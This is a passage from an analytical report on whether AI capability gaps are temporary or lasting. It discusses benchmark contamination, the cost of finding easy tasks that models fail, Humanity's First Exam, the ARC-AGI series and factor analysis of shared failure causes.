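| Secret, same kinds | 60% | 27% | 33 points |
| Secret, other kinds | 60% | 39% | 21 points |

Failures on the published items fell 15 points more than failures on the secret items of the same kinds. Those 15 points come from fixing the published questions themselves and make up 31% of the 48-point fall.

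But the developer could also have generated synthetic data for each published kind, which would help with the secret items too. The third group shows this effect, since failures on secret items of the published kinds fell 12 points more than failures on the other kinds. In total, targeting accounts for 27 of the 48 points, or 56%. The remaining 21 points are general improvement, unless the developer found the other kinds on its own and targeted them too.

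The 12-point difference is less certain than the 15-point difference. If changes vary between items with a standard deviation of 40 points, the difference between two groups of 100 has a standard error of about 6 points. If all the items of the same kind improve or stay the same together, the standard error rises to about 13, and a 12-point difference could easily be due to chance. The 15-point difference is safer because both groups cover the same kinds of task.

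Publishing a random selection of items also keeps the starting failure rates of the published and secret items similar. Suppose instead the tester publishes the items that fail most often, at a rate of 90%, and keeps secret others that fail 60% of the time. A general gain of 2 in log-odds would cut the first rate by 35 percentage points and the second by 43. The published items would appear to have improved less, which could hide a real targeted fix.

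GSM1k has a rough version of the "before" column in two old models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K. Each scored about the same on GSM1k as on GSM8K. The gap in later models is therefore less likely to come from GSM1k having harder questions, although models this weak may score about the same even when one set is harder.

### Signs of ARC-style training data

ARC Prize (2025) reported evidence that a leading model's training had included ARC-AGI puzzles. People see these puzzles as coloured grids, but models receive them as grids of numbers, and the prompt doesn't mention ARC or the colour each number represents. Even so, Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC uses. Chollet and colleagues and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) repeat the same quotation, so the three publications report a single observation.

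Matching both colours to the right numbers is good evidence of exposure, because a model that paired the ten colours with the ten numbers at random would get both right once in 90 tries. It is much weaker evidence of a targeted fix, because the public puzzles have been online since 2019 and could have entered the training data with everything else. ARC Prize says it can't tell whether the exposure was deliberate, or exactly how much it helped.

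Training on similar puzzles could affect a model's score on private puzzles even if none of them leaked. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model write and solve new puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, nearly every private puzzle would resemble one from training. Testing the model on secret puzzles of the same kind can't detect this, so the paper recommends that private puzzles differ in kind from the public ones, like the third group in the example above.

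Traces of training in a model's behavior don't always suggest a targeted fix. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two models kept explaining unfamiliar games as versions of Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban. The knowledge of those games came from training, but here it led to mistakes.

Outsiders can seldom do better than this with a commercial model because they don't see its training data. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from sealed items and from models with known data. Bhatia could explain his model's failure because he had made every training example himself. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes iGSM, a generator of school maths problems with more than 90 trillion solution templates. Researchers can use it to train a model only on short problems and then test it on longer ones, knowing exactly what it has seen. Models trained this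 way are usually small, though, and their results may not hold for the largest ones.

### Whether a repaired gap counts as closed

Suppose developers or automated researchers could repair any gap within days of finding it. One side would say jaggedness had ended, because users would rarely encounter a failure. The other would say that needing a separate repair for each gap proves that general ability had not transferred.

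The second side's main argument comes from Chollet and colleagues, who say that AI reasoning works only where training has covered the subject well enough, while human reasoning has no such limit. This overstates the contrast, because people also reason worse about things they know little about. Still, ordinary people can solve ARC puzzles without practising on thousands of them. However, Chollet's own test for artificial general intelligence is that nobody can still create tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and an AI could pass it regardless of how the gaps were closed.

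The two sides are partly talking about different quantities, the number of gaps open at once and the rate at which new ones appear. In a steady state, the number open equals that rate multiplied by how long each gap lasts. If 40 appear every month and each lasts three months, 120 are open at any time. If developers cut the repair time to a week, only about 9 are open, but 40 still appear every month. Quick repair can therefore reduce the number of open gaps without any transfer between skills, whereas transfer would also reduce the number that appear. In the turnover version of the lasting view, new gaps keep appearing at a steady rate as old ones are quickly repaired, which can be true even if most users never notice a failure.

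The best evidence would come from repairing one skill and testing others that the repair didn't target. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) rebuilt GSM-NoOp, a set of maths problems containing irrelevant details, and traced Llama-3.3-70B's failures to the stage where it selects which operations to perform. Strengthening a few of the model's attention heads, components that pass information between words, corrected about half of the failures without retraining. The next step would be to test the same change on legal questions or travel plans that contain irrelevant details. If failures there also fell, the repair would have improved a general ability to ignore distractions rather than just performance on maths problems.

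Evidence of targeted training doesn't by itself show that an improvement is narrow, because a model can learn a general skill from targeted data. Zhang, Da and colleagues noticed that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting to GSM8K. They doubted that the developer had excluded the test data from that model's training alone, and thought it more likely that a strong enough model learns elementary reasoning even if it has seen the test.

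Counting the new examples each successive repair takes would also help to tell a general improvement from a series of targeted fixes. Ability is becoming more general if the hundredth repair takes far fewer examples than the first and untreated kinds of task improve along with the treated ones, but not if every repair takes as many as the last and the untreated kinds don't improve. For measuring closure time, a gap counts as closed once it meets the threshold, however the developer fixed it. To claim that the unevenness itself is temporary, researchers would also need to see fewer failures of kinds that nobody told the developer about.

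## Measuring how hard it is to find new easy tasks that models fail

Developers can train a model on published failures, but not on failures nobody has thought of yet. Testers can learn how many of these remain only by looking for them. They can measure how hard the search is by counting the candidate tasks they try, or the person-hours they spend, per confirmed failure.

Finding new easy tasks that models fail should take more effort with each model generation if the transient view is right, and remain easy if the lasting view is. This may be the best way to distinguish the two views because it doesn't depend on a fixed list of tasks. A battery stops being informative once models reach top scores on it, and a failure cohort tracks only gaps already found. A new search can find recent gaps in skills that no battery tests.

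Chollet's test for artificial general intelligence is the extreme case, in which it is impossible to create "tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI" (ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024).

No search can prove that it is impossible to find an easy task that the model fails, though. If searchers try n candidates and the model fails none of them, they can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than about 3/n of such candidates. That limit is about 3% for 100 candidates and 0.3% for 1,000. To make Chollet's criterion usable, a tester has to set a threshold, such as fewer than one failure per 1,000 candidates, and say what kinds of candidate it covers.

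### What a search has to hold fixed

Suppose searchers write 1,000 candidate tasks and confirm that the current generation of models fails 100 of them. A year later they write another 1,000 by the same rules, and the next generation fails 20. The average number of candidates needed to find one failure has risen from 10 to 50. If the candidates are independent, the 95% interval for this fivefold rise runs from about threefold to eightfold. If each candidate takes six minutes to write and test, the average time to find a failure has risen from one person-hour to five.

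Comparing how hard it is to find these tasks across model generations is fair only if the searchers, the tools, the human pass rate, the number of attempts and the type of task stay the same. Changing any of these can affect the result as much as a new generation of models does.

The number of attempts is the easiest to overlook. The model in the worked example on regression to the mean fails 500 of 10,000 items 60% of the time and the rest 3% of the time. If searchers count an item as a failure when the model fails at least one of four attempts, they will record about 1,580 failures, or one for every 6 candidates. If they require at least three failed attempts out of four, they will record about 240, or one for every 42.

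The difficulty of finding failures also depends on the tools a model can use. On ActiveVision, Fable 5 failed 82 of 85 questions without code and 42 with it, so allowing code would roughly double the number of candidate tasks needed to find each failure.

Lowering the required human pass rate could hide the whole rise in the example above. If searchers accept only tasks that at least 90% of adults can solve in the first year, but lower the threshold to 60% in the second, they might add 80 failures to the 20 and conclude that nothing has changed.

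The type of task can decide the outcome by itself. In November 2026, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, after Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that AI still can't drive a car everywhere a person can, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old does without training, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports. If he is right about robots, a search that admits physical tasks will find failures almost at once, even if a search for questions with typed answers has run dry. A tester should therefore report a separate search cost for each type. (Driving wouldn't count as an easy task anyway, since LeCun himself says it takes a teenager 20 hours of practice. Other users also replied that driverless cars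 already carry paying customers.)

The test needs more candidate tasks as failures become rarer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure share from 10% to 5%, searchers need about 430 candidates per model generation. For a drop from 2% to 1%, they need about 2,300.

### Whether the finds are of new kinds

Twenty failures could come from 20 weaknesses, or from one weakness that searchers found 20 times. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, helps to tell these cases apart. It gives the chance that the next find will be of a kind nobody has found so far:

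chance of a new kind ≈ kinds found exactly once / all finds.

This works because if any one of the finds had come last, it would have been new only if no other find was of the same kind. The share of finds that would have been new in that position is the number of one-offs divided by the total.

Suppose the searchers in the example double their effort to 2,000 candidates per generation and get 200 failures from the first generation and 40 from the second. If 60 of the 200 and 4 of the 40 are one-offs, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is 60/200 = 30% for the first generation and 4/40 = 10% for the second.

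Dividing the number of candidates tested per failure by the share of failures that are of a new kind gives the number of candidates needed to find a new kind of failure. This is 10/0.30 ≈ 33 for the first generation and 50/0.10 = 500 for the second. Finding a failure takes five times as many candidates in the second generation, but finding a new kind of failure takes fifteen times as many. If failures had become rarer while the share of new kinds stayed at 30%, the second generation's remaining weaknesses would be as varied as the first's.

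These estimates are rough when there are few one-offs. If the number of one-offs varies like a Poisson count, the 95% interval is about 23% to 39% for the 30% estimate and about 3% to 26% for the 10% estimate. Small collections also tend to contain a larger share of one-offs, because searchers have had less chance to find the same kind twice. To compare the generations fairly, the tester should repeatedly draw 40 of the 200 earlier failures at random and count the one-offs in each draw.

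The answer also depends on what counts as a kind. There will be many more one-offs if miscounting mugs and miscounting birds are treated as two kinds than if all miscounting is one. The tester should define the categories before the search and have the failures sorted by people who don't know which model produced them. Searchers also have to keep failures that resemble earlier ones. If they discard them, nearly all the finds will be one-offs and the estimate will be close to 100% for any model.

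### Humanity's First Exam

In May and June 2026, Google DeepMind searched for easy tasks that leading models fail. It published the resulting test on 24 November in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers began with blunders that people had posted on X and Reddit after model releases. They expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts, drawing on public lists of model failures and elementary reasoning exams, and used the set to define 23 categories of basic ability. They then wrote new questions, called seeds, for each category. One seed shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model has to count the mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them.

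A seed had to meet three conditions:

- It tests a single ability.
- At least one of five panel models gets it wrong at least once in four attempts. The panel consisted of GPT-5.5, two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) and two versions of Gemini 3.1 (Pro and Flash-Lite).
- Reviewers judge that it is simple to explain, that people can solve it without expertise, and that a leading model's failure on it would be shocking.

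This produced 321 seeds. The condition about the panel is loose, because five models with four attempts each have 20 chances to make an error. A question that every model gets wrong 3% of the time would qualify 46% of the time (1 − 0.97²⁰). A question could also qualify if only Flash-Lite ever got it wrong. The 321 seeds therefore pool failures from across the panel, and many may be chance errors.

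The final test has 544 prompts in 136 families. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each family has a seed and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. Fewer than half of the 321 seeds therefore became families. Only 20 of the 23 planned categories have any prompts. Following strict instructions, such as a ban on certain words, has 13 families, causal reasoning has 2, and structural analogies have none. If the researchers had spent equal effort on every category, those numbers would suggest where easy-task failures had become scarce. Without a record of the effort, an empty category could equally mean that nobody searched it for long.

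Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed question in the final set correctly. This doesn't guarantee that every question is easy, because a question that only 60% of adults can solve would pass that check about 48% of the time. But the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which suggests that most of the questions are easy.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models without web search or code. The five best answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. They averaged 85.8% on the strict consistency score, which requires a model to answer all four prompts in a family correctly on all four attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this measure, at 92.4%. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

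The drop from 97% to 85.8% is smaller than independent errors would produce. A model passes a family only if it answers all 16 prompts correctly. If it were right 97% of the time on every prompt and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual score is much higher because errors are concentrated in some families, and most families have none.

Astra got 2.2% of its answers wrong and missed 7.6% of the families, or about 10 of the 136. If all its errors fell in those families, it failed about 29% of attempts there. Its failure rate on individual prompts could be higher, but under an entry rule that requires a model to fail at least half of 20 attempts, many of its remaining errors wouldn't count as confirmed failures. The five best models also all scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough, so they can do these tasks, but not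 dependably.

The single-attempt scores are arguably more surprising, because the leading models scored higher than the human raters' 90.8%. The comparison is inexact, since the raters' figure comes from the seeds and the models' scores also cover the variants, but it still suggests that the leading models have few remaining gaps on this set. Some of the improvement since the spring is regression to the mean, and models released later also have an advantage because nobody chose the questions on the basis that those models failed them.

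Most of the remaining errors involve pictures. Kelly and colleagues classify 73% of wrong answers as failures of visual perception, which may share a cause. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) divides these failures further, with misjudged positions, directions or paths accounting for 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects for 23%. The test has 316 prompts with an image and 228 without. After allowing for that difference, a prompt with an image produced about twice as many errors as a text prompt. More reasoning time helped considerably with text and symbols but much less with pictures.

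### What the exam leaves open about search cost

The exam measures how dependable models are on a set of easy tasks. Measuring how hard it is to find easy tasks that models fail would also require knowing how many candidates the researchers tried and how long they spent. In describing the selection, Kelly and colleagues give the number of seeds that passed, 321, but not the number they rejected. If they tried 600 candidates, failures were easy to find in the spring of 2026, but if they tried 20,000, failures were already scarce.

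Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark of expert-level questions, has a better record of its search. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, contributors tried more than 70,000 questions on the models, which failed about 13,000 of them, and the organisers kept 2,500. That is about 5 tries for each question the models failed and 28 for each one in the final test. These figures don't apply to easy tasks, but they show that organisers can count the failed attempts in a large public search.

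Google has now opened a public search for easy tasks as well. Rojas reports that until 15 December 2026 anyone can submit everyday questions that current models get wrong, and that the prizes are $50,000 worth of merchandise from Kaggle, the Google-owned site that hosts the exam. The competition could provide the missing number if Kaggle logs the questions people try before they find one worth submitting. The submissions alone would overstate how easy failures are to find, because people leave out the questions that models answered correctly.

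Even a complete log wouldn't be comparable with the spring search, since thousands of strangers may be better or worse than a team of researchers at finding easy tasks that models fail. A cleaner comparison would have the same researchers write new seeds under the same rule, test them on the newest models, and count every candidate. They should also count each model's failures separately. Otherwise, replacing Flash-Lite with a stronger small model could make failures look rarer even if the leading models hadn't changed.

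### The ARC-AGI series as repeated searches

Chollet and his colleagues have looked for tasks that people can solve and AI can't three times since 2019, and succeeded each time.

| Version | Format | Human results | Early AI results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Static grid puzzles | Average of 64.2% | 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Static grid puzzles | Average of 60%; at least two people solved each task | 3.0% for o3 on its medium setting |
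| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Interactive games without instructions | People can solve every game | Leading systems mastered none |

The average for version 1 comes from Morris and colleagues' example of the jaggedness index. The figures for version 2 come from *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Version 1 of ARC-AGI stayed hard for models for about five years. GPT-4o had reached only 5% by 2024, but in December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set within the competition's spending limit, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had trained that preview on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training. By the more generous of two measures, version 3 stayed hard for about six months, from its release in March 2026 to GPT-6 Astra's results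 in September.

That result is weaker support for the transient view than it seems, because it shows how quickly models master a set of tasks once it exists, not how much effort it takes to make the next set. ARC Prize had been working on version 2 since 2022 and had started on version 3 by December 2024, so version 2 took about three years and version 3 at least 15 months. The projects overlapped, and elapsed time isn't person-hours, so these figures don't show whether making such tasks is getting harder or easier. But version 3 did take longer to make than Astra took to approach the maximum score. If that continues, researchers may always be able to find new easy tasks that models fail, yet rarely have a set that models haven't already mastered.

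Part of the cost of making these tasks is public. ARC Prize tested version 3 on about 500 members of the public, paying them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game completed. If each person attended one session, the basic fees came to about $57,500, or $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, compared with about $5 per task for the people who solved version 1's puzzles. These figures cover checking that people can do the tasks, but they leave out the cost of inventing them, which is the cost that should rise if such tasks are growing scarce.

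The human results are also weaker than one would expect for easy tasks. An average of 60% means that a typical person failed two in five of version 2's tasks, and the rule that at least two people must solve each task would admit some that most people can't do. When ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of version 3's games, it means that people have shown each game to be solvable, not that everyone solves all of them. Its baseline for each level includes only the players who completed that level. Many individual ARC tasks may be easy by a 90% standard, but a tester would have to check each one against that standard and would probably discard a large share. On that reading, the series shows that people could still find tasks that suit human minds better than AI, which is less than Chollet's criterion requires.

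### One game, two scores

Whether version 3 is nearly solved depends on the software around the model. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. Astra's best score there was 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations to fit. Astra scored 99.9% with this harness, for about $19,000. Scores depend on how many moves the model uses as well as whether it finishes. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra on its maximum setting used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

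The difference is even larger on the low reasoning setting, where Astra scored 17.5% in the Standard harness and 98.0% in the Provider Adapter. Someone searching for failures would still find plenty with the Standard harness but almost none with the Provider Adapter.

There is a good case for either. Human players had no notepad, but they remembered what they had just seen and thought, so the Provider Adapter gives the model something people already have. But ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should manage with the Standard harness, which also lets ARC Prize compare developers on equal terms. For a test of jaggedness, the Provider Adapter seems the better choice, because a model that fails only when it loses its train of thought may still be able to learn the game. The tester has to choose before seeing the scores and use the same harness for the next search.

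### When the searchers change the format

The move from puzzles to games makes the series harder to interpret. Version 3's early results show that models failed many interactive games in the spring of 2026, but not whether ARC Prize could still have found static puzzles that people solve and AI can't. If such puzzles had become scarce, that would be turnover. If they were still plentiful, the gaps in static reasoning had lasted as well.

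Failures in a familiar format can also become rare because developers have learned to train for it. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data in a few hours. It solved about 76% of version 1's public evaluation tasks, close to the far larger o3 preview's score on the semi-private set, but only about 17% of version 2's. Scarce failures in one format are therefore weak evidence of general ability. In every round, a tester should search the old format and at least one new one, and report the effort for each separately.

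The next version of ARC-AGI may not use easy tasks at all. ARC Prize says it is exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation, and Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation, which few people find easy. If the designers are changing direction because they could no longer find easy tasks that models fail, that would be fairly good evidence for the transient view, given how long they have been looking. But they may simply find the new questions more interesting. A short report on what they tried and abandoned would show which explanation is right.

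### What else can move the search cost

People who search for tasks that models fail get better with practice. They learn that models miscount overlapping objects or miss a changed word in a famous riddle, and they write more tasks like that. The number of candidate tasks per failure then falls, or rises less than it would have if the searchers hadn't improved, which biases the test toward the view that uneven capabilities are lasting. Running the old model on the new candidates corrects for this. Suppose the old model failed 100 of 1,000 candidates last year and the new model fails 60 of this year's 1,000. The number of candidates per failure seems to have risen from 10 to about 17. If the old model fails 200 of this year's candidates, the real rise is from 5 to about 17, which is more than threefold.

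To compare the old and new models fairly, searchers have to write the candidate tasks without trying them on either model first. Otherwise, the set will be biased against the model they used. Many searchers prefer to probe a model and follow up its odd answers, which probably finds more failures. In that case, the tester can randomly assign each searcher to the old or the new model without saying which it is.

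With automated search, the number of candidate tasks per failure and the human time per failure can suggest opposite conclusions. Suppose one language model writes 100,000 candidates overnight and another fails 100 of them. That is 1,000 candidates per failure, which suggests failures are scarce, but perhaps only a few minutes of human work to find each one, which suggests they are abundant. Both numbers are worth publishing. The candidate count is more informative about the model under test, as long as the same generator writes the candidates each time, while the hours are more informative about whether a determined person can still find a failure. Checking the failures then takes the most work, since showing each of the 100 to 50 people requires 5,000 human answers. The model that writes the candidates may also share the weaknesses of the model it is testing, and never produce the tasks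 that would expose them.

What counts as an easy task can change even when the written rule stays the same. Kelly and colleagues, for example, require that a failure be shocking compared with what the model seems capable of. In 2023 few people would have been shocked when a model misread a crowded diagram, but the same mistake looks absurd now that models prove theorems. More tasks qualify under such a rule as models improve, so failures could seem as common as ever even while models were failing less. Defining easy tasks by a measured human pass rate avoids this problem, provided that the tester draws each new group of people from the same population.

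Designers also stop searching when they have enough tasks. A team that needs 400 puzzles will publish about 400 whether they took a month or three years to find, so the size of a benchmark tells us almost nothing about how hard the search was. Stopping at a target does little harm if the team records how many candidates it tried. If the 20th failure turns up at the 1,000th candidate, the standard estimate of the failure share is 19/999, or 1.9%, close to the 2% estimate from finding 20 failures in a search set in advance at 1,000 candidates.

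Searches that find few or no easy tasks that models fail are likely to go unreported, because their organisers have no benchmark to publish. A team that finds only four such tasks in three months will probably move on to harder ones. Outsiders would then see only the successful searches, and easy-task failures would look plentiful until they had almost disappeared. To prevent this, the team should announce the size and rules of the search before starting, and publish the count even if it is zero.

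## Testing whether failures share a few causes

Failures that look different may share a cause, so sorting them by appearance can mislead. Miscounting mugs and misreading a clock, for example, could both come from trouble locating things in a picture. If they do, models that are unusually bad at one should tend to be unusually bad at the other. A tester can therefore look for failure rates that rise and fall together across models.

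### Removing ability and difficulty

The analysis needs a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. Each cell records how often that model failed that item in repeated attempts, since a single failure could be a chance slip rather than a real gap. Testing 30 models on 300 items, with 20 attempts per item, would take 180,000 answers.

Raw failure counts nearly always correlate, because weak models fail more of everything. The tester therefore first removes each model's overall ability and each item's difficulty, using an *item response model*, a tool from educational testing. Its simplest form is

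log-odds of success = θ − b,

where θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes a fuller version that gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here c is the chance of guessing right, and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. With five answer options, c is 0.2, so a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty is right 60% of the time. Ignoring discrimination can create false clusters, because weak models fail highly discriminating items more often than the simple form predicts, which makes those items seem to share a cause.

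The tester then subtracts the expected failures from the actual ones and checks whether the differences correlate across models more than they would in shuffled data. For each item, a program shuffles the differences among the models, which breaks any link between items. It then removes the averages again and records the strongest pattern. The strongest pattern in the real data should be stronger than those from at least 950 of 1,000 shuffles.

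### Six models and six items

The two tables below show invented results for six models. Each number counts the failures in 20 attempts. In the first table, models A, B and C share a deficit.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 14 | 13 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| B | 12 | 11 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
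| D | 9 | 8 | 7 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 11 |
| E | 6 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| F | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Average | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

In the second, the failures are scattered.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 8 | 13 | 15 | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| B | 12 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
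| D | 15 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 14 | 7 | 11 |
| E | 6 | 11 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| F | 3 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Average | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Each model's average and each item's average are the same in both tables, so averages can't tell the tables apart. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses plain averages instead of log-odds. The expected count in a cell is the model's average plus the item's average, minus the overall average. For model A on item 1, that is 11 + 9 − 8 = 12. It failed 15 times, so the leftover is +3. Its expected count on item 4 is also 12, but it failed 9 times, so the leftover is −3.

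All the leftovers in both tables are +3 or −3, and only their arrangement differs. In the first table, models A to C have +3 on items 1 to 3 and −3 on the rest, and models D to F have the reverse. In the second, a different set of three models has +3 on each item.

*Factor analysis* looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that account for many scores at once. It splits each leftover into

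loading × factor score + error.

Each model has a factor score, and each item has a loading. In the first table, a single factor accounts for all the variation in the leftovers. Models A to C have a score of 1 and models D to F a score of −1, while the loadings are +3 for items 1 to 3 and −3 for items 4 to 6. This factor is a *deficit factor*, a shared component that makes a model fail several different-looking items together. In the scattered table, the strongest factor accounts for only a third of the variation.

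In a table this small, the strongest factor would typically account for about half the variation even if the leftovers were random, so with six models only a very high share means much. The first table easily meets that standard. If its leftovers were assigned to the models at random, separately for each item, all six items would line up this exactly about once in 100,000 tries.

The average correlation between items can't distinguish the two tables, because it is −0.2 in both. Removing the averages forces each model's leftovers to add up to zero, so a model that does worse than expected on some items must do better on others. With six items of equal variability, this alone makes the average correlation −1/(6 − 1) = −0.2. The individual correlations do differ, at +1 or −1 in the first table and +0.33 or −0.33 in the second.

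The same arithmetic makes a deficit factor relative. The leftovers would look the same whether models A to C were weak on items 1 to 3 or unusually good at items 4 to 6.

More seriously for a test of jaggedness, this method can't detect a weakness that all the models share equally. If every model in the first table had failed items 1, 2 and 3 five more times, the analysis would treat those items as harder and the leftovers wouldn't change. The perceptual deficit on the Wechsler test is largely of this kind, since all six models did much worse on the perceptual tests than on the verbal ones. If every current model has the same structural limit, the analysis will remove it along with the item difficulties. Adding groups of people to the table as extra rows helps, because the differences between people and models then become part of the variation to explain.

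### Prediction and repair

Factor analysis finds a strongest factor even in noise, so a deficit factor should also predict failures that the tester didn't use to find it. The tester splits the items in half, estimates each model's factor score from one half, and predicts failures on the other. In the first table, items 1, 2, 4 and 5 suggest that model B has the deficit. Based on model B's average and item 3's average, the tester would predict 7 failures on item 3. The deficit adds 3, for a total of 10, which matches the actual count. Over many items and models, these predictions have to be more accurate than ones based on ability and difficulty alone.

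Variants of the same question must stay in the same half, or the prediction may succeed only because that question appears in both. A harder test puts different formats in each half, so that failures on clocks, for example, are used to predict failures on subway maps.

Kearns ran a test of this type on general abilities, using scores from 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning tasks. Kearns withheld each subtask in turn, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and predicted the top fifth of scores on the withheld subtask. The mean squared error was 1.16 on a log-odds scale, compared with 3.56 for predictions from model size alone, so the other subtasks provided useful information beyond size. But the errors were far larger for two subtasks, Temporal sequences (5.88) and Web of lies (4.84), so shared abilities predicted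 the best models' scores on them poorly.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) summarised each model's scores on standard benchmarks as a few general capabilities. They then fitted the relationship between these capabilities and performance on agent tasks, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. The fitted relationship accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent. This supports the idea that different skills have something in common, but it doesn't show that different failures come from a shared deficit.

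Even a successful prediction doesn't prove a common cause. Older models might fail both halves of a test because their developers hadn't yet trained them for either. A more convincing test is to change one ability and see whether the others change too. Reynolds suggests that if a system's reasoning dropped by half, its maths, reading comprehension and planning should all get worse. He doesn't report any such experiments, and acknowledges that they are difficult when outsiders can't see inside the model.

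A repair can test whether failures share a cause. If a repair cuts model A's failures on item 1 from 15 to 9, its failures on items 2 and 3 should also fall by about 6, because the three items have the same loading. Its failures on items 4 to 6 should stay about the same. If only item 1 improves, the three items may not share a cause, or the developer may have patched that one question.

Outsiders can try an easier version by giving the model an accurate written description of each picture, which has to include positions and shapes without giving away the answer. If the model's failures on mugs, clocks and ropes all disappear, the shared problem is probably in taking in the picture, not in counting or reasoning.

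### One factor or several

The main studies analyse total scores on tests or subtasks, not failures on single items. They show which skills vary together across models, but provide little direct evidence about what causes a particular failure.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. The factors explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. The statistical fit was poor. The comparative fit index was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues expected this because the analysis had to estimate 81 loadings from only 29 models. A second, Bayesian analysis, which copes better with small samples, grouped the tasks similarly.

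*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) instead found a *general factor*, on which every test loads positively. It explained 65.6% of the variance in scores on 12 tests given to 591 models. A weaker second factor combined specialised knowledge with reading.

*ADELE technical blog* takes the disagreement over whether there are three factors or one as a sign that such studies don't meet the preconditions for finding the structure of abilities, such as a sufficiently diverse set of tests. Some of the disagreement is also about how to describe the results, because three correlated factors can often describe the same scores as one general factor plus several narrower ones. The three factors in the 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues correlated with each other at 0.22 to 0.51.

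The categories that test makers choose don't necessarily match the factors. Ilić and Gignac expected their tests to form four groups taken from research on people: reasoning, maths, reading and specialised knowledge. That model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. Similarly, 73% of wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam were classified as failures of visual perception, but this doesn't show that models prone to one such failure are also prone to the others. If models that are unusually bad at counting objects aren't also unusually bad at following paths, "visual perception" covers at least two weaknesses.

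A strong general factor is compatible with extreme jaggedness, because correlations across models don't measure how even any one model is. If every model scored exactly 40 points lower on pictures than on words, the two scores would correlate perfectly. The general factor does seem to contradict Karpathy, who said that people's abilities are highly correlated and implied that AI's aren't. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The AI figure is probably inflated, because half of the tests had hundreds or thousands of questions, which makes scores more reliable, and none measured spatial ability. Among the six shortest tests it was 0.63, still higher than in people.

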